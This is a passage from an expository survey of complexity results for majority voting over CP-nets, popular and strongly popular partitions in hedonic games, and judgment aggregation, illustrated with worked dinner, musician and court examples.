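Many researchers use conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, which Craig Boutilier and colleagues introduced. A CP-net has one vertex for each issue, and an arrow from issue A to issue B if the voter's preference about B depends on A. Each issue also has a table of the voter's preferred values, all else being equal. The main results on majority voting with CP-nets are in Lukasiewicz and Malizia's *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018). In its introductory example, a voter choosing a dinner prefers meat to fish whatever the wine, red wine with meat, and white wine with fish. The CP-net therefore has one arrow, from the main dish to the wine.

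An improving flip changes a single issue to the value that the voter prefers, given the other issues as they stand. The voter prefers outcome β to outcome α if a sequence of improving flips leads from α to β, and β is then said to dominate α. At dinner,

fish and red → fish and white → meat and white → meat and red,

so three short statements rank all four dinners. Most CP-nets leave some outcomes incomparable. A voter who would like both a swimming pool and a library, with neither wish depending on the other, has no improving sequence from "pool only" to "library only" or back.

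Lukasiewicz and Malizia consider yes-or-no issues and networks without cycles. Each voter then has exactly one favourite outcome, which an algorithm finds by setting the issues one at a time in the direction of the arrows. Dominance, the comparison of two arbitrary outcomes, is harder because an improving sequence may have to change an issue and later change it back. An issue can flip back only after another issue with an arrow into it has flipped, so it flips at most as many times as there are directed paths ending at it. Lukasiewicz and Malizia assume that there are only polynomially many paths between any two issues. An improving sequence is then short enough to serve as a proof, which puts dominance in NP. Without this assumption, it is not known whether dominance is in NP. For networks with cycles, dominance is PSPACE-complete.

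### A formula inside one voter's preferences

Dominance is also NP-hard, and the proof introduces the main gadget used in the results that follow. Call the two values of each issue "off" and "on". For each variable of a formula, the network has two issues, T and F. The variable is true if only T is on, false if only F is on, and undecided if neither is. The voter always prefers both T and F on. Each literal in a clause has an issue that the voter prefers on when the variable's value makes the literal true, and off otherwise. Each clause has an issue that the voter prefers on when at least one of its literal issues is on, and off otherwise.

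Let α be the outcome with every issue off, and let β have the variable and clause issues on and the literal issues off. On the way from α to β, each variable passes through a stage in which only T or only F is on. Neither can go off again, so the variable takes only one truth value. All the clause issues can go on only if these truth values satisfy the formula. The clause issues can stay on after the literal issues go off, because no flip is compulsory. The voter therefore prefers β to α exactly when the formula is satisfiable. This proof needs at most three arrows into any issue, whereas the earlier proof by Boutilier and colleagues needed six.

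### Optimal and optimum outcomes

In a group with one CP-net per voter, β beats α if more than half of all voters prefer β to α. A voter who finds the two incomparable therefore has the same effect as one who prefers α, whereas a rule that compared only supporters with opponents would ignore that voter. An outcome is majority optimal if no other outcome beats it, and majority optimum if it beats every other outcome. These are also called weak and strong Condorcet winners, respectively. There is at most one optimum, and if it exists, it is the only optimal outcome because all the others lose to it.

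Pareto voting requires unanimity rather than a majority, so β beats α only if every voter prefers β. In Lukasiewicz and Malizia's example with three diners, all three prefer meat and red to fish and red. Two prefer meat and red to meat and white, so meat and white is not majority optimal, but it is Pareto optimal. Meat and red beats every other dinner by majority, but no dinner beats all the others unanimously.

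| Question | Pareto voting | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Does β beat α? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is α optimal? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Does an optimal outcome exist? | always yes | Sigma-2-complete |
| Is α the optimum? | solvable in logarithmic space | Pi-2-complete |
| Does an optimum exist? | in P | Pi-2-hard, in D-2 |

Before this paper, researchers had only exponential-time upper bounds for most of these problems.

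The upper bounds for majority voting follow from the form of the questions. To prove that β beats α, one lists more than half of the voters and gives an improving sequence for each. Let s stand for such a list. Then

α is optimal ⇔ for every β and every s, s fails to prove that β beats α,

α is the optimum ⇔ for every β ≠ α there is an s that proves that α beats β.

In the first line, the two "for every" quantifiers form one block, so the bounds are the same as for the town's question, coNP for verification and Sigma-2 for existence. In the second line, the "there exists" quantifier over proofs s is inside the "for every", so the two cannot merge. Verification is therefore already a Pi-2 question, even for a single outcome. If voters' preferences were easy to compare, as they are when each CP-net is a tree, s would be unnecessary and both checks would be in coNP.

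Existence of an optimum appears to need three quantifier blocks, of the form "there is an α such that for every β there is an s". Lukasiewicz and Malizia lower this bound by splitting the question in two. An optimum exists exactly when some outcome is optimal and every optimal outcome is the optimum. The first condition is a Sigma-2 question. The second fails if there are α and β such that α is optimal and does not beat β. Both properties are in coNP, so whether the second condition fails is a Sigma-2 question, and whether it holds is a Pi-2 question. The problem is therefore in D-2, the class of problems that join one Sigma-2 question and one Pi-2 question with "and", just as DP joins one from NP and one from coNP. D-2 contains both Sigma-2 and Pi-2 and lies inside Theta-3. Lukasiewicz and Malizia leave open where the problem falls between Pi-2 and D-2.

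### Why unanimity is easier

Under Pareto voting, any voter's favourite outcome is optimal, because that voter will not agree to replace it. An optimum, which must beat every other outcome, exists only if all voters have the same favourite, and this is easy to check.

Deciding whether a given outcome is Pareto optimal is nevertheless coNP-complete, even with two voters. The proof uses two copies of a formula. In voter 1's network, the variables of the second copy can be switched on only after all clauses of the first have been switched on, and in voter 2's network the roles of the copies are reversed. The outcome with every issue off is Pareto optimal exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every outcome that voter 1 prefers to this one has some issue on in the first copy and none in the second, while voter 2 prefers only outcomes with the reverse, so no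 outcome is better for both. If the formula is satisfiable, both voters prefer the outcome with the variable and clause issues of both copies on.

With two voters, "more than half" means both, so the proof also shows that checking whether an outcome is majority-optimal is coNP-hard. The argument about a voter's favourite outcome shows that such an outcome always exists with two voters.

### Four diners and no winner

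Larger groups may have no optimal outcome. Expressed as dinners, Lukasiewicz and Malizia's example has these four voters:

| Voter | Preferences | Resulting ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | meat over fish; red with meat, white with fish | meat-red, meat-white, fish-white, fish-red |
| 2 | white over red; meat with white, fish with red | meat-white, fish-white, fish-red, meat-red |
| 3 | fish over meat; white with fish, red with meat | fish-white, fish-red, meat-red, meat-white |
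| 4 | red over white; fish with red, meat with white | fish-red, meat-red, meat-white, fish-white |

Each dinner loses to another by three votes to one, so none is a majority winner. Meat-red beats meat-white, meat-white beats fish-white, fish-white beats fish-red, and fish-red beats meat-red.

Voting on one issue at a time does not help this group. If the dish comes first, voters 2 and 4 cannot choose one without knowing the wine, and if the wine comes first, voters 1 and 3 cannot choose one without knowing the dish. Research on issue-by-issue voting often assumes that the issues can be put in one order so that no voter's preference on an issue depends on a later one. Lukasiewicz and Malizia drop this assumption and collect each voter's whole CP-net at once.

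### Six voters who evaluate a formula

To prove that existence is Sigma-2-hard, Lukasiewicz and Malizia turn a formula ∃X ∀Y not-F(X, Y) into six CP-nets over the same issues. The issues fall into three groups:

- The formula issues are the T and F issues for all variables, the literal and clause issues, and a small tree of "and" issues. The last of these can go on only when every clause issue has gone on.
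- The alarm issues are one detector for each outer variable, which can go on while both T and F are on, and a tree of "or" issues. The tree carries a signal if a detector is on, or if any formula issue other than the T and F issues of the outer variables is.
- Two switches, U1 and U2, are used to challenge an outcome.

An outcome is well-formed if no issues are on except T and F issues of outer variables, with at most one on for each variable. Such an outcome encodes values for some or all of the variables in X. The main challenger, C, has only U1 and U2 on.

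| Voter | Preferences | Vote on C against a well-formed outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | U1 on. While U1 is off, the formula gadget works as above; once U1 is on, all its issues are better off. U2 on only while all clauses register as true. Alarm issues off. | for C exactly when some assignment that extends the encoded values satisfies F |
| 2 | The same, with U1 and U2 exchanged. | the same |
| 3 and 4 | Formula issues off. U1 on only while the alarm is on, and U2 on only while U1 is on. | never for C |
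| 5 | U1 on, and U2 on while U1 is on. Everything else off. | always for C |
| 6 | U2 on. All other issues on while U2 is off, and off once it is on. | always for C |

Voters 1 and 2 encode the formula, and voters 5 and 6 always vote for C. A challenger needs four of the six votes, so C wins if voters 1 and 2 also vote for it and gets only two votes if they do not. Voters 3 and 4 handle the outcomes that are not well-formed.

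### The two values of x

For F(x, y) = (x or y) and (not-x or not-y) and (not-x or y), the election has 27 issues if the two-literal clauses are used directly. There are four issues for the variables, six for literals, three for clauses, one "and" issue, one detector, ten "or" issues and two switches. The election therefore has 2^27, or about 134 million, possible outcomes.

In the well-formed outcome for x = 0, only the F issue of x is on. Voter 1 can reach C from there in 19 improving flips. The voter first turns on the T issue of y, which sets y = 1, and then a true literal in each clause (y in the first, not-x in the other two). The three clause issues follow, then the "and" issue, U2 and U1. Once U1 is on, the voter prefers all formula issues off and can turn them off one by one. Voter 2 can do the same with the switches exchanged. Together with voters 5 and 6, this gives C four votes,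 so C beats x = 0.

Starting from the outcome for x = 1, voter 1 cannot turn U2 on. The T issue of x cannot go off until U1 is on, and after that no literal can go on. The literal not-x therefore cannot go on, so the second clause can be satisfied only by not-y and the third only by y. The two issues of y cannot satisfy both clauses, because neither issue can go off again while U1 is off. Voter 1 does not prefer C, and neither does voter 2.

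The proof must also rule out every other challenger to x = 1. The table gives the votes.

| Outcome on trial | Challenger | Voters for the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | C | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| x undecided | C | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| x = 1 | C | 5, 6 |
| x = 1 | any outcome with a y, literal, clause or "and" issue on | at most 1, 2, 6 |
| x = 1 | any outcome with an alarm issue on | at most 3, 4, 6 |
| x = 1 | the same outcome with U1 on | 1, 5, 6 |
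| x = 1 | the same outcome with U2 on | 2, 6 |
| x = 1 | x undecided | 3, 4, 5 |
| x = 1 | both T and F of x on | 1, 2, 6 |

No challenger gets more than three votes, so x = 1 is majority optimal. The outcome with x undecided loses because the satisfying assignment x = 0 and y = 1 is still available from it.

The switches are the reason voter 2 is not a copy of voter 1. If both unconditionally preferred U1 on, turning on U1 alone would win the support of voters 1, 2, 5 and 6, and x = 1 would lose even though no y makes F true.

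### Outcomes that encode nothing

Almost all of the 134 million outcomes are malformed, and each of these must lose to some other outcome. Suppose U1 and U2 are off and some y, literal, clause, "and" or alarm issue is on. The alarm lets voters 3 and 4 turn on U1 and then clear the rest. Voters 1 and 5 also prefer the outcome with only U1 on, so it wins with four votes. Without the alarm, a proposal just to clear a stray y issue would get only the votes of 3, 4 and 5 and fail on a tie. If U1 or U2 is already on, clearing everything else wins the votes of 3, 4 and 5, plus voter 1 if U1 is on or voter 2 if U2 is on. When both T and F of an outer variable are on, the detector sets off the alarm, and voters 1, 3, 4 and 5 prefer the outcome with the pair cleared and U1 on.

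That leaves outcomes whose only fault is a switch:

- An outcome with U1 alone on loses to the one with both switches on, by the votes of 2, 3, 4 and 5.
- An outcome with both switches on loses to the one with U2 alone on, by the votes of 2, 3, 4 and 6.
- An outcome with U2 alone on loses to the one with both off, by the votes of 1, 3, 4 and 5.

C is one of these outcomes, so it never wins the election. In the running example it belongs to a majority cycle. It beats the outcome with everything off, which beats the outcome with only U2 on, which beats C. If the quantified formula is false, C beats every well-formed outcome and the group has no winner. If the formula is true, the values of X that make it true give an outcome that nothing beats.

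The number of voters stays at six however long the formula is, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of issues.

A smaller version with three voters shows that recognising an optimum is Pi-2-hard. It keeps voters 1 and 3 and adds a voter whose favourite is C. C beats every malformed outcome, and it beats a well-formed one exactly when the encoded values of X can be extended to a satisfying assignment. So C is the optimum if and only if every X has a Y that satisfies F. In the running example, C gets one vote out of three against x = 1 and is not the optimum. No other outcome can be the optimum, because none beats C. Deciding whether an optimum exists is therefore also Pi-2-hard. These results need at least three voters, because majority and Pareto voting coincide when there are two.

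### Plurality instead of majority

Under max voting, β beats α if the voters who prefer β outnumber those who prefer α and also outnumber those who find the two incomparable. If three of seven voters prefer β, two prefer α and two cannot compare them, β wins under max voting but not under majority voting.

This small change makes a win harder to prove. For a majority, it is enough to give improving sequences for four of the seven voters. For max voting, one must also show that the other two groups are small, and there is no known short proof that a voter does not prefer α. An algorithm can query an NP oracle twice per voter, with all queries made in parallel, and compare the totals. Deciding whether β beats α is Theta-2-complete under max voting, compared with NP-complete under majority voting.

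Malizia (2018), in *More Complexity Results about Reasoning over (m)CP-nets*, proves that deciding whether a max-optimal outcome exists is Sigma-3-complete, settling a problem that earlier work left open. Membership follows from counting quantifier blocks. The statement "β does not beat α" has the form ∀∃ because Theta-2 lies inside Pi-2. The preceding "for every β" merges with the ∀, and "there is an α" adds the third block. For the existence of a max optimum, by contrast, Malizia gives only a Sigma-3 upper bound.

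Rank voting is computationally easier. A voter's rank for an outcome is the length of the shortest improving sequence from it to the voter's favourite, and the group prefers the outcome with the smaller total. In a CP-net without cycles, this length is the number of issues on which the outcome differs from the favourite. Taking the majority choice on each issue across the voters' favourites therefore gives a winner, so one always exists. (The four diners above get a four-way tie.) Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2022), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets: Max and Rank Voting*, show that the remaining rank-voting problems are P-complete, which means that they can be solved in polynomial time but parallel computing probably cannot speed them up much. However, rank voting ignores much of each CP-net, since two voters with the same favourite count alike even if they disagree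 about everything else.

### Where a quantifier disappears

The second level requires both a large choice of outcomes and a large choice of challengers. Some researchers study local winners, which have to beat only their neighbours, the outcomes that differ from them on a single issue. Each outcome has only n neighbours, and each voter's table shows directly which of two neighbours the voter prefers. Lukasiewicz and Malizia note in their survey of earlier results that checking a local winner is easy and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

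Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, study voters who have a fixed opinion on every issue and prefer the package that agrees with them on more issues. If a package goes against the majority on some issue, changing that issue alone gives each voter in the majority one more point of agreement and every other voter one fewer, so the changed package beats the original. Only a package that follows the majority on every issue can therefore be undefeated. When the number of voters is odd, there is exactly one such package, so deciding whether an undefeated package exists reduces to checking that one. Baharav and colleagues prove that this check is still coNP-hard.

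In their example of the check failing, there are five voters and three issues. Three voters each say yes to a different issue and no to the other two. The remaining two voters say yes to everything. Each issue has a three-to-two majority in favour, but the first three voters each agree with "no to everything" on two of the three issues, so that package beats "yes to everything" by three votes to two. The group therefore has no weak Condorcet winner.

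Baharav and colleagues also identify elections in which the majority package is undefeated. This holds if at least three quarters of the voters agree on every issue. It also holds if one can order the issues, and reverse the wording of some, so that each voter's yeses all come at the beginning or all at the end. An algorithm can test for such an order in linear time.

In *Preference Aggregation with Incomplete CP-nets*, Haret, Novaro and Grandi allow tables with missing entries, because people may know what they want only in some circumstances. They study the complexity of dominance and optimality for groups of such voters. Li, Vo and Kowalczyk, in *Majority-rule-based preference aggregation on multi-attribute domains with CP-nets*, study how to find majority outcomes in practice without ranking all the alternatives. Ali, Yang and Zilles (2023) began to analyse approximate ways of combining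 voters' CP-nets in *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets*. Computing an optimal combination takes exponential time for one natural objective, but Ali, Ogundare and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets*, prove that a simple and efficient method comes within a factor of 4/3 of the optimum for a class that includes all tree-shaped CP-nets.

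Candidates can also be built from parts other than issues. In *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (2026), a candidate is a matching, a set of pairs in which nobody appears twice. If each voter either approves or disapproves of every matching, one with the most approvals cannot lose a majority vote against another. A weak Condorcet winner therefore always exists, just as coarse preferences guaranteed a nonempty core in Boolean hedonic games, but deciding whether a strong one exists is coNP-hard. With affine utility functions, deciding whether either kind of winner exists is coNP-hard. Judging by their number of quantifiers, these coNP-hard problems could be as hard as Sigma-2.

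## Partitions that no majority would replace, and the effect of uniqueness

Agents can also vote on how to divide themselves into groups. In a hedonic game, a blocking coalition can leave without the consent of the agents it abandons, but in a majority vote between two partitions those agents vote too. One partition is more popular than another if more agents prefer it than prefer the other. A partition is popular if no other partition is more popular than it, which makes it a weak Condorcet winner. It is strongly popular if it is more popular than every other partition.

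Peter Gärdenfors introduced these ideas in 1975 for matchings, which divide people into pairs and singles. When each pair must join people from opposite sides of a market and nobody is indifferent, every stable matching is popular. Anyone who gains from a switch has a new partner, and that partner must lose, since otherwise the two would have blocked the original matching. If anyone may pair with anyone, there may be no popular matching, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Checking whether a given matching is popular is still easy. Each possible pair gets a weight equal to the votes its two members would cast for the switch minus those against, and a standard algorithm finds the rival matching with the largest total.

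Larger groups make both problems harder. In *Settling the Complexity of Popularity in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games*, Bullinger and Gilboa (2024) prove that deciding whether a popular partition exists is Sigma-2-complete when agents judge a group by the sum or average of their values for its members. Felix Brandt and Bullinger had already shown that verifying whether a given partition is popular is coNP-complete for both kinds of game. The existence problem is in Sigma-2 because the votes between two partitions are easy to count. If groups may have at most three members, verification is still coNP-complete, but existence is only known to be NP-hard.

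### Five musicians and no popular partition

The additive reduction is based on a game with five agents, who can be pictured as three violinists, v₁, v₂ and v₃, and two pianists, p₁ and p₂. Each violinist and p₁ value each other at 1, and each violinist and p₂ value each other at 2. Any two violinists value each other at −7, as do the two pianists.

The five have 52 partitions. Any group of three or more loses a vote to the proposal that its members split up, and so does a pair who play the same instrument. If a pianist is alone, some violinist is too, and pairing them helps both. This leaves the six partitions in which both pianists have a violinist. Three of them form a majority cycle:

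| Partition | Value to v₁ | Value to v₂ | Value to v₃ | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: v₁ with p₁, v₂ with p₂, v₃ alone | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |
| B: v₃ with p₁, v₁ with p₂, v₂ alone | 2 | 0 | 1 | C |
| C: v₂ with p₁, v₃ with p₂, v₁ alone | 0 | 1 | 2 | A |

The pianists get 1 and 2 in every case and abstain, so each vote goes two to one. The other three partitions form a similar cycle, and the game has no popular partition.

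Without v₃, the other four musicians would have two popular partitions. Swapping the pianists helps one violinist and hurts the other, so the two ways of pairing everyone tie. Bullinger and Gilboa therefore replace v₃ with a set of agents who encode a formula and have an alternative to joining a pianist. A popular partition exists exactly when no majority would favor bringing these agents back to a pianist.

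### Two assignments and a margin of one vote

The reduction starts from a formula ∃X ∀Y D(X, Y) with n outer and n inner variables, where D is a DNF with m terms of three literals each. The formula is true if some X leaves no Y that makes every term false. The game has these agents:

- Every literal has an agent. The agents for x and not-x share two companions, t and f, and the agent for each inner literal has a companion of its own.
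- Every term has an agent, and m − 1 fillers like to be with the term agents.
- The pianists p₁ and p₂ remain, but two crowds, V₁ and V₂, replace the violinists v₁ and v₂. Each crowd has 2n + m members.

The proposed partition encodes the outer assignment. For each outer variable, the agent for the true literal pairs with t and the agent for the false literal pairs with f. The agents for the inner literals pair with their companions, and the term agents join the fillers. Finally, p₁ joins V₁ and p₂ joins V₂.

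A rival partition encodes the inner assignment. In it, p₁ leaves V₁ to form a group with all the term agents and the agents for the true literals, outer and inner, while p₂ moves from V₂ to V₁. The values decide who would want to be in the new group:

| Agent | Value in the proposed partition | Value in the new group with p₁ |
|---|---|---|
| True outer literal | 1/2 | 1 |
| False outer literal | 4 | 1 |
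| Inner literal | 1/2 | 1 |
| Term agent | 0 | 5 minus 2 for each literal of its term in the group |
| p₁ | 2n + m | 1 for each other member |

Most votes cancel out. Each literal agent that moves gains, and the companion it leaves behind loses. V₁ gains because it now has the better pianist, and V₂, which is the same size, loses. The pianist p₂ is indifferent, and so is p₁ if the new group contains one literal for every variable and all the term agents. An incomplete assignment or a missing term agent would lose p₁'s vote.

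The fillers and the term agents therefore decide the result. All m − 1 fillers lose because their companions have left. A term agent gains if its term has at most two true literals, since 5 − 4 = 1, and loses if it has three, since 5 − 6 = −1. Among these agents, the rival wins by m to m − 1 if every term is false and loses if any term is true.

### The vote on the running formula

The running example uses the DNF not-F(x, y) = (not-x and not-y) or (x and y) or (x and not-y). Its terms have two literals instead of three, so the term agents' value for p₁ has to drop from 5 to 3 and their value for p₂ from 6 to 4. There are 25 agents, including five in each crowd. The table gives the votes for and against the rival.

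| Agents | x = 0, rival y = 1 | x = 1, rival y = 1 | x = 1, rival y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outer literal and companion t | 1–1 | 1–1 | 1–1 |
| True inner literal and its companion | 1–1 | 1–1 | 1–1 |
| V₁ and V₂ | 5–5 | 5–5 | 5–5 |
| Two fillers | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Three term agents | 3–0 | 2–1 | 2–1 |
| Total | 10–9 | 9–10 | 9–10 |

With x = 0, the reply y = 1 makes all three terms false, and the rival wins by one vote. With x = 1, one term is true whatever y is, and the rival loses by one vote.

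A rival to the proposal for x = 1 might use the agent for not-x in place of the agent for x. All three term agents would then gain, but the agent for not-x would move from a companion it values at 4 to a group it values at 1. Even if the agent for x moved to f and gained, the vote would tie at 10–10, which is not enough to defeat the proposal.

For the converse, Bullinger and Gilboa show that any popular partition must have the proposed form, apart from a possible exchange of p₁ and p₂. Suppose p₁ is in a group with literal or term agents and p₂ is with V₁. Then p₁ can move to V₂ and p₂ can take p₁'s place. V₁ loses, but V₂ gains and every literal or term agent in the group prefers p₂, so more agents prefer the new partition than the old one, as in the majority cycle of the five musicians. If instead p₂ is with the literal or term agents and p₁ is with V₁, moving p₂ to V₁ and p₁ to V₂ helps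 both V₁ and V₂, whose members outnumber everyone who could lose. Once p₁ and p₂ are with V₁ and V₂, the remaining agents can do no better than their intended companions.

### A star with six leaves

When agents judge groups by averages, the problem is Sigma-2-complete even without negative values. In additive games without negative values, putting all agents in one group is always popular, for the same reason that it is core-stable.

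The fractional reduction uses a star, in which a centre and six leaves value each other at 1 and the leaves value one another at 0. In a group with j leaves, the centre gets j/(j + 1) and each leaf gets 1/(j + 1), so the centre prefers more leaves and the leaves in its group prefer fewer. A group with four or more leaves loses to the same group with one leaf removed. If the group has three leaves, the centre can take the other three and keep one of the old ones. This change wins by four votes to three, because the centre and the three new leaves gain while the three old leaves lose. Groups with fewer than three leaves lose to larger ones, so no partition is popular. If the star has only five leaves, a partition that groups the centre with three of them is popular.

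Bullinger and Gilboa attach one star to each term. Each term agent pairs with its star's sixth leaf, which leaves a star with five leaves. If every term is false, all the term agents can leave for a group that encodes the two assignments. Their votes cancel those of the abandoned leaves, and one more agent, who prefers the new group, casts the deciding vote.

### Winning every vote

A strongly popular partition exists if there is a partition π such that, for every other partition π′, more agents prefer π to π′ than prefer π′ to π. The condition for a popular partition is the same, but with "at least as many" in place of "more". Two partitions cannot both beat each other, so a game has at most one strongly popular partition. The game for the running formula has exactly two popular partitions, which both encode x = 1 and differ in which crowd has which pianist. They tie, so neither is strongly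 popular.

*Complexity of Unambiguous Problems in Σ₂ᴾ* (Gilboa, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) studies questions of the form "is there an X such that for every Y" for which there can never be more than one suitable X, and calls such problems unambiguous. A quantified formula may have many winning outer assignments, and most reductions preserve the number of solutions, so it is unclear how to reduce such a formula to a problem that allows only one.

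A stronger reason to doubt Sigma-2-completeness is that a "no" answer has a short proof. We say that partition S stops partition π if π does not beat S. Of any two partitions, at least one stops the other, so some partition stops at least half of the others. We put it on a list, set aside the other partitions it stops, and repeat with those that remain. If n bits are enough to encode a partition, only one is left after at most n rounds. When there is no strongly popular partition, some other partition stops that one too, so a list of at most n + 1 partitions stops every partition in the game. For the five musicians, seven partitions are enough to stop all 52. Gilboa and colleagues obtain their bound from a similar lemma about tournaments by Paul Erdős.

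A "no" answer therefore means that there is a list such that every partition fails to beat at least one entry on it. This condition has the form ∃∀, so the problem is in Pi-2 as well as Sigma-2. If the problem were Sigma-2-complete, the two classes would be equal and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

The argument fails for ordinary popularity because ties no longer count against a candidate. If the outcomes form separate majority cycles of three, with ties between the cycles, each outcome loses to only one other, so a list that defeats them all must include every outcome. The argument also requires comparisons to be easy, so it does not cover majority optimum outcomes over issues, which are also unique but hard to compare.

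### The class PCW

To classify strong popularity exactly, Gilboa and colleagues define a new class, PCW, for "polynomial Condorcet winner". Its defining problem has 2ⁿ candidates, each a string of n bits, and m voters, each a Boolean circuit C that turns a candidate into a number. Voters prefer candidates with higher numbers. The question is whether

∃x ∀y ≠ x: more circuits have C(x) > C(y) than have C(y) > C(x).

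PCW contains every problem that reduces to this one. Its place among the other classes is

Delta-2 ⊆ PCW ⊆ PTW ⊆ S2P ⊆ ZPP^NP ⊆ Sigma-2 ∩ Pi-2.

PTW is the corresponding class for tournaments in which a single circuit, rather than a set of voters, decides each match. This may allow more patterns of wins and losses. Richard Stearns proved that some tournaments among N candidates need about N/log N voters, which is exponentially many when N = 2ⁿ. S2P contains problems for which every "yes" instance has a proof that withstands every objection, and every "no" instance has an objection that defeats every purported proof. One quick test is used to check each proof against each objection. The list of partitions above is such an objection. ZPP^NP contains the problems that a randomised algorithm with an NP oracle can solve without error in polynomial time on average.

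With one voter, the problem is Delta-2-complete. An algorithm can use the NP oracle to find the highest number by binary search, then check whether two candidates attain it. The problem is no harder with two voters, because a winner must be a favourite of both. A candidate that either voter liked better would at least tie with it. The algorithm finds the two maxima separately and checks that exactly one candidate attains both. The exact complexity is open for any fixed number of voters above two.

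### Building circuits out of agents

Gilboa (2026), in *Complexity of Strong Popularity in Hedonic Games*, proves that deciding whether a strongly popular partition exists is PCW-complete for additive games, and for fractional games even without negative values. Membership is straightforward, since a circuit can compute an agent's value from an encoded partition. For hardness, the game has to evaluate arbitrary circuits. In the additive case it works as follows:

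1. More than half of the agents want only to be with one another and with m voter agents, one for each circuit. Any partition that separates them loses, so they form a main group.
2. Each input bit has an agent for 1 and an agent for 0, who refuse to be together. One joins the main group and the other pairs with an alternative partner outside it, which is just as good.
3. Each gate has a similar pair, with values that place the agent for the correct output in the main group.
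4. Each of the agents for bits and gates has m copies that share its preferences. An error in the computation costs at least m + 1 votes, more than the m voter agents could make up.
5. A voter agent values the agent for 1 at its circuit's jth output bit at 2ʲ. It therefore ranks partitions as the circuit ranks strings.

Only partitions that encode an input and evaluate every gate correctly can be strongly popular. All agents except the voter agents are indifferent between any two such partitions, so a vote between them has the same result as the circuits' vote on the two encoded inputs. The alternative partners matter because a strongly popular partition must be unique. If an agent outside the main group had two equally good places to go, the two resulting partitions could tie.

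In the fractional version, every agent except the voter agents gets an average value of exactly 1 in all of these partitions. Adding someone the agent values at 1 therefore leaves its average unchanged, while adding someone it values at 0 makes it worse off, so 0 can serve in place of a negative value.

Additive games become easy when there are no negative values. Only the partition that puts everyone in one group can be strongly popular, since it gives each agent the most it can get. Another partition ties with it exactly when no agent has a positive value for anyone in a different group. Gilboa therefore only has to draw a line between two agents whenever at least one values the other, and check whether the resulting graph is connected.

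Gilboa and colleagues prove that a problem about dice is also PCW-complete. One die beats another if it is more likely to roll the higher number than the lower. Each partition of a weighted graph's vertices defines a die with one face per vertex. The number on a face is the total weight of the edges from its vertex to that vertex's own part, including a loop to itself. The problem is to decide whether one die beats all the others. They reduce strong popularity to this problem by giving the vertices loops of widely spaced weights. These loops fix the outcome of every comparison between faces of different vertices, so the result depends only on comparing each vertex's face on one die with its face on the other. Those comparisons correspond to the agents' votes.

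### Changing a single comparison

Small changes to a question can add or remove uniqueness and alter its complexity, although all the questions below have the form ∃∀:

| Is there an X such that every other Y … | At most one X? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| gets a lower number than X from a given circuit? | yes | Delta-2-complete |
| gets a different number from X from that circuit? | no | Sigma-2-complete |
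| gets a lower number than X from both of two circuits? | yes | Delta-2-complete |
| gets a lower number than X from at least one of two circuits? | no | Sigma-2-complete |
| loses a vote to X, for partitions in an additive game? | yes | PCW-complete |
| does not win a vote against X, for such partitions? | no | Sigma-2-complete |

The complexity therefore depends not only on the quantifiers but also on whether the comparison leaves room for more than one winner.

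Uniqueness has this effect when the form of the question guarantees it. Deciding whether there is exactly one solution is a different problem. For the running formula, there is exactly one x such that no y makes F true, but other formulas have several such x or none. Gilboa and colleagues prove that deciding whether there is exactly one is Pi-2-hard. The problem is in D-2 because it combines a Sigma-2 question, whether at least one such x exists, with a Pi-2 question, whether fewer than two exist.

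## Checking in advance that majority judgments will be consistent

When a group votes on several linked propositions, the result can be a view that no single member could hold. In the standard example, three judges hear a contract case. Proposition p is that there was a binding contract, and q is that the defendant broke the promise. The defendant is guilty if both are true.

| | p | q | p and q |
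|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this case in 1993, and the field that studies such votes is now called judgment aggregation. Majority cycles are another instance, with the propositions "a is better than b", "b is better than c" and "c is better than a". Any ranking of the three candidates makes one or two of these propositions true. In the three-voter cycle used earlier to introduce the weak Condorcet winner, each voter accepts two of them, and the majority accepts all three.

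A group can avoid such contradictions by voting only on p and q and deriving the verdict from the result. This is easy to compute, but it can override a unanimous opinion. If three people each accept only one of p, q and r, and each accepts a different one, they all accept "p or q or r". But the majority rejects p, q and r separately, so the rule rejects "p or q or r" too. The Kemeny procedure instead picks a consistent view that disagrees with the members' judgments as few times as possible in total. Determining what such a view contains is Theta-2-complete. *Complexity of the Winner Determination Problem in Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss and de Haan, 2015) confirms this for a general version of the problem.

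The alternative is to keep majority voting and check beforehand that the majority judgments on the propositions will always be consistent. Endriss, Grandi and Porello prove in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2012) that this check is Pi-2-complete. A committee that always votes on the same questions needs to run the check only once, so the complexity matters for groups whose questions keep changing, such as software agents that must repeatedly agree on what to believe or do.

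### Safe agendas and the median property

An agenda is a finite set of propositional formulas that contains the negation of each of its members. For every formula in the agenda, a judge accepts either the formula or its negation, and the formulas a judge accepts are that judge's judgment set. A judgment set is consistent if some truth assignment makes all its formulas true. The number of judges is odd and at least three, and the majority rule accepts each formula that more than half of the judges accept. An agenda is safe for the majority rule if the majority rule always produces a consistent judgment set when every judge's judgment set is consistent.

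Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe found that an agenda guarantees consistent majority judgments exactly when it has the median property, which means that every inconsistent subset of the agenda contains an inconsistent subset of at most two formulas. The court's agenda lacks this property because the set {p, q, not-(p and q)} is inconsistent, but any two of its formulas are consistent together.

The median property makes an agenda safe. Suppose the majority view is inconsistent. By the median property, it contains an inconsistent set of one or two formulas. More than half of the judges accept each formula in this set, and any two majorities share a member, so some judge accepts the whole inconsistent set. This contradicts the assumption that all judges are consistent.

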